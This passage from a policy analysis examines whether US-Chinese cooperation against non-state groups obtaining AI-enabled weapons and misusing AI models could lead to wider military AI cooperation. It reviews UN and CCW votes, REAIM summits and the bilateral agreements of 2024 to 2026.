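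The work continued after relations first deteriorated. Nigeria's old fuel left for China in December 2018, when the two countries were already in a trade war and the United States had just tightened its rules on civil nuclear exports to China. Joint activity then dwindled. The summits, which had given leaders a regular reason to announce results, had ended in 2016, and the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria were politically harder to reach. The Beijing centre continued under Chinese management and has worked with the IAEA.

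For drones, the training centre would be easier to copy than the reactor conversions. American and Chinese specialists could teach customs officers from West Africa or the Gulf to recognise drone components and trace their serial numbers, without showing each other any military technology. Such training would also suit Qi, who wants US-Chinese cooperation to build up poorer states' capacity instead of excluding them from technology. The reactor conversions depended on a substitute that did the same job without the danger. A drone motor has no such substitute, since the same motor works equally well for a farmer and a militia.

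### A norm against arming non-state groups

The norm against nuclear terrorism influenced the governments and suppliers that a terrorist group would have needed, none of which wanted a nuclear attack traced back to them. It did not change the minds of al-Qaida or Aum Shinrikyo. How much the norm added is uncertain, because fissile material was very hard to obtain anyway.

Governments have at least begun to write down a similar concern about autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mainly under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 the treaty's members adopted 11 guiding principles by consensus, so neither the United States nor China objected. One principle is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups". This is advice to armies about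 their own weapons and creates no duty to control what civilian companies sell.

The General Assembly has gone slightly further in naming the danger. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a December resolution, expresses concern about "proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". None of the four operative paragraphs deals with sales, transfers or theft, and the main request is for CCW members to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the resolution as a "modest approach" because it did not launch treaty negotiations.

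The third set of texts comes from REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Participants at the 2024 summit in Seoul called for preventing the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction to states or non-state actors, including terrorist groups. This call concerns what AI might help a group build, so it applies more to the misuse of AI models than to the supply of armed drones.

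| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| General Assembly committee on autonomous weapons, 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| General Assembly on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
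| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| CCW decision on new rules, November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

The United States has changed its position more than China has. In 2023 it supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records as passing in committee by 164 votes to 5, with China among eight abstentions. The Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States among the opponents, with Russia, Israel and North Korea. China abstained again. The 2026 version also had broad support,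 judging by the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These votes are weak evidence of either government's views on terrorists, because each was on a whole resolution and the American objection was about something else. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation's explanation of its vote on the separate military AI resolution, which Washington had supported in 2024. The delegation feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. That objection would apply to a new UN body for inspecting AI, but much less to a joint investigation of a company that ships drone parts to the Houthis.

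The United States and China both endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague, but only the United States endorsed the one in Seoul. Neither signed the final declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

The CCW still includes both. In September 2026 its members agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November they decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening formal negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a stronger text. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations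 agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The members did not decide whether the new rules will be binding.

Even a binding accord might not cover the drones that armed groups are likely to use first. The provisional definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. A homing drone whose operator picks the target would probably fall outside it, as would an unassembled motor, camera and recognition program. To reach non-state groups, negotiators would have to add a rule on transfers, perhaps one obliging states to keep both complete weapons and specialised guidance systems from unauthorised users.

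A broad treaty on military AI is less likely still. In *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Yang reports a Tsinghua lecture in which Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, called a global convention unrealistic in the present climate. But Geiss saw wide agreement that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. These points of agreement did not include keeping AI weapons from non-state groups, although that would restrict the major powers less than requiring human control, because they would not have to give up any of their own weapons.

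## Whether the shared interest could lead to wider military AI cooperation

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, but none of their announced agreements covers weapons held by non-state groups. The one official announcement that mentions such groups concerns their access to AI models. Qi and Zheng argue that small steps against misuse could build trust and stabilize the wider relationship. This trust is less certain to extend to the two countries' own military AI.

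### Official talks from 2023 to 2025

Biden and Xi decided to set up a working group on AI when they met in northern California in November 2023. Both governments worried about what AI could do in war, but Magnier reported in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that each also feared that limiting its own capabilities would give the other an advantage.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts to discuss military AI, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Zheng, in Chan's collection, says the meeting produced nothing substantive because the two sides saw the threats differently and American politics was in transition.

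Biden and Xi reached the Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. This one sentence of common ground took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says that after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides promised to continue cooperating on AI. But according to Stokes and Remler, China raised the subject only in general terms, and no talks had followed by the spring of 2026.

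### The agreements of 2026

Non-state actors became part of the official agenda in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use such a model against the financial system. During the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

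The September announcements were broader and vaguer. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the quoted passages, neither government defined an incident or mentioned non-state actors or the May protocol.

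The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this agreement separately from the eight outcomes, which include the AI dialogue.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. The day after the meeting, he went further and told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

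The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's position, not a joint agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

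| Commitment | The two countries' own forces | Non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | Covered, for nuclear use only | Not covered |
| Beijing, May 2026: protocol on powerful models, as Bessent described it | Not covered | Covered, for access to models |
| Washington, September 2026: AI dialogue and incident channel | Not specified | Not specified |
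| Washington, September 2026: planned memorandum on military crises | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions, as Bessent described it | Covered | Not covered |

The two governments could use the incident channel to warn each other about a terrorist drone if both chose to treat the attack as an AI incident. Most drones that armed groups fly today would not qualify, because a person steers them.

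### What Beijing has said about terrorists and AI

In its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked governments, and major powers in particular, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also asked them to reduce the risk that it will proliferate, but the paper is mainly about how armies should behave.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls on countries to work together against the misuse and malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. In Washington in September 2026, Xi proposed that the United States and China "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", but the published remark did not name terrorists.

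The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2025), a more technical document, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is close to Chan's concern about malicious uplift. The 2023 wording is broad enough to include drone guidance software, but it sets no rule on who may buy the drone or its parts.

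### A common enemy

The argument for wider cooperation starts from a threat that both countries face. Zheng considers working together against non-state actors easier than military or economic negotiations because it does not require either country to restrain its own AI. Chan agrees that such work requires neither broad trust nor strategic alignment.

The shared interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons from non-state actors provides only a limited basis for wider military cooperation. The United States and China could keep the same terrorists away from their AI models while each builds autonomous weapons to use against the other. Neither would learn from this work whether its rival might accept limits on its own forces.

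Even supporters of cooperation have doubts about whether the shared interest could lead to wider military AI cooperation. In the May interview with Hass, Chan said that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its military AI. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, expects no voluntary concessions from either side and warns that recognising a shared risk will not by itself overcome suspicion. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that further meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

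The two governments also disagree about which groups are terrorists, and some of those groups have state sponsors. Xinhua's summary of the September outcomes says that Trump and Xi want Iran to keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but it does not mention the drones and missiles that Iran supplies to the Houthis.

Misuse of models raises a similar problem. Stokes and Remler say that Beijing's use of AI against dissidents complicates any discussion of misuse, as does mutual distrust over COVID-19. If China sent the United States a list of people who had misused AI, American officials would have to ask whether it included peaceful critics of the Communist Party.

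Qi's first condition for cooperation, that it be "problem-oriented", offers a partial answer. It means dealing with specific dangerous uses and leaving political values aside. The two governments need not agree on who is a terrorist to stop their companies' models from helping anyone make a pathogen. This approach is harder to apply to drones, because a government that backs a militia may regard the militia's strikes as legitimate warfare. A narrow rule could still cover acts that both governments condemn, such as attacks on civilian airliners.

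### Limited joint tasks

Qi's second condition is that cooperation be incremental and modular, starting with small, well-defined projects. Qi suggests that both countries adopt similar guardrails on answers to chemical and biological questions, that regulators and research institutes hold limited technical exchanges, and that experts work through scenarios together.

The two countries already cooperate in a comparable way against drugs. Xinhua reports that they recently solved multiple cases involving new psychoactive substances and precursor chemicals, and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Precursor chemicals and drone parts both have lawful uses, and dealers can resell both to criminals. Investigators could likewise exchange the names of front companies that buy drone parts.

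Sharing information might also expose each country's capabilities. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, favours AI talks partly for this reason. Chu said the talks would show Americans where China was succeeding and failing, and asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This makes the talks worth attending for Washington but gives Chinese officials good reason to say little. Sun, too, thinks openness about strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve soon.

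The risk of revealing sensitive information depends on the task. A report that someone tried to misuse a model may reveal what the company can detect and what the model can do, while the serial number on a captured drone motor reveals almost nothing about either country's forces. In this respect, tracing weapon parts would be a safer place to start than model misuse, which the two governments have put first.

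#### Accusations about Chinese models

Cyberattacks are an especially awkward starting point because Washington regards Chinese AI as part of the problem. Before the September talks, American officials floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Washington also worried that China would develop a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos.

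The Americans also had a commercial complaint. In June, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on the stronger model's outputs. In November, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence was to keep its technological lead.

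Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say the Trump administration sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that more American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

If criminals use open-weight Chinese models to break into banks, Chinese banks are at risk as well as American ones. Both governments would have a reason to agree on safeguards before release. But if those safeguards discouraged open release, they could hurt the many leading Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Beijing could easily see the safeguards as another attempt to hold China back.

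Qi's third condition, that safety measures be compatible with development, becomes difficult to meet here. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Chinese negotiators may still find it hard to separate a safety rule from a trade restriction when the same American officials discuss both.

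### Working trust

Qi expects repeated practical work to create trust, procedures and perhaps a shared working culture. O'Hanlon, by contrast, argues in his reply to Chan that efforts to detect or deter illicit activity are likely to succeed only if the major powers act with "shared purpose" and do not use advanced technologies against each other. He thinks China and Taiwan should reach a political settlement that both can accept, which is a much larger task than exchanging information about hackers.

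The history of drug cooperation gives O'Hanlon some support. In August 2022, Beijing suspended counternarcotics work and several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments restored both at the November 2023 summit that also launched the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Contacts between officials did not protect any of this work from disputes over Taiwan. But drug cooperation recovered and has since led to arrests, so a suspension need not be permanent.

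Success in one area does not necessarily spread to another. Joint U.S.-Chinese work on nuclear security continued after the trade war began, but it did not lead to limits on either country's nuclear arsenal.

Some Americans doubt that China would keep its promises. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that Beijing has a poor record on earlier agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They reply that the United States already has a policy on the responsible military use of AI, so its diplomats can press China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits. Some critics also fear that diplomacy encourages accommodation, but Stokes and Remler answer that talks let Washington give Beijing firm warnings. These replies suggest that talks carry little risk for the United States, but they do not explain how Washington would know whether China was complying.

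### From Lima to other weapons

Zheng considers the Lima agreement largely symbolic, but also proof that rivals can agree that a danger is unacceptable. Zheng wants the two governments to set further "red lines" for AI and then promote them in regional and global forums.

Sun proposes two ways to extend the agreement. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, or they could apply it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Unofficial talks could work out which weapons to include. Sun also wants experts to break nuclear operations into steps and identify where AI creates danger, because a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

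Stokes and Remler would add conventional weapons. They ask, for example, what should happen if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. They consider military AI the most manageable subject for the two governments, since both want to avoid accidental escalation. Sun, by contrast, would strengthen existing principles on military questions without rushing into substantive talks, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks, including terrorist use of AI.

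The argument for gradual cooperation assumes that non-state threats are the easier subject. But the United States and China reached the Lima agreement by negotiating directly about nuclear weapons, without first working together on terrorists' use of AI. In 2026, non-state actors were on the agenda first, in May, followed by human control of military AI in November. That sequence fits the gradual argument, but the two presidents also met three times that year as relations improved, which could explain both developments.

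Bessent's description of the November agreement leaves its scope unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Taken literally, the first phrase could rule out a small drone that picks its own target, while the second would probably allow it as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. The two governments would need to settle that difference before they could write a rule for their own forces, and the rule would still not bind a militia.

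### Talks for appearance's sake

Both governments have reasons to hold talks even if they expect little from them. In May, Bessent doubted that the two countries would be talking about AI at all if Beijing held the lead, Lawder reports. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". Chan thinks Xi wants to present China as a leader in global AI governance. Stokes and Remler say one benefit for Washington is that it would look responsible if China walked out.

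Cooperation has produced few results so far. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The choice of negotiators also suggests that the talks will not focus on weapons. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September during talks on economics and trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this arrangement is likely to steer the dialogue towards export controls and the governance of AI models. The analysis also identifies a practical advantage,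 which is that the trade teams meet relatively often and have a stable channel.

Talks that begin for show can still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts valued the September summit's working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. An incident channel would help in a crisis whatever the leaders' motives, provided each side knows whom to call and what to report.

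A more demanding test would be a joint promise not to supply autonomous weapons to non-state groups and to secure both countries' stocks against theft. This would link counterterrorism to military AI, because both armed forces would take on obligations. The United States might not welcome such a promise, because it has armed non-state partners such as the Kurdish-led forces in Syria.
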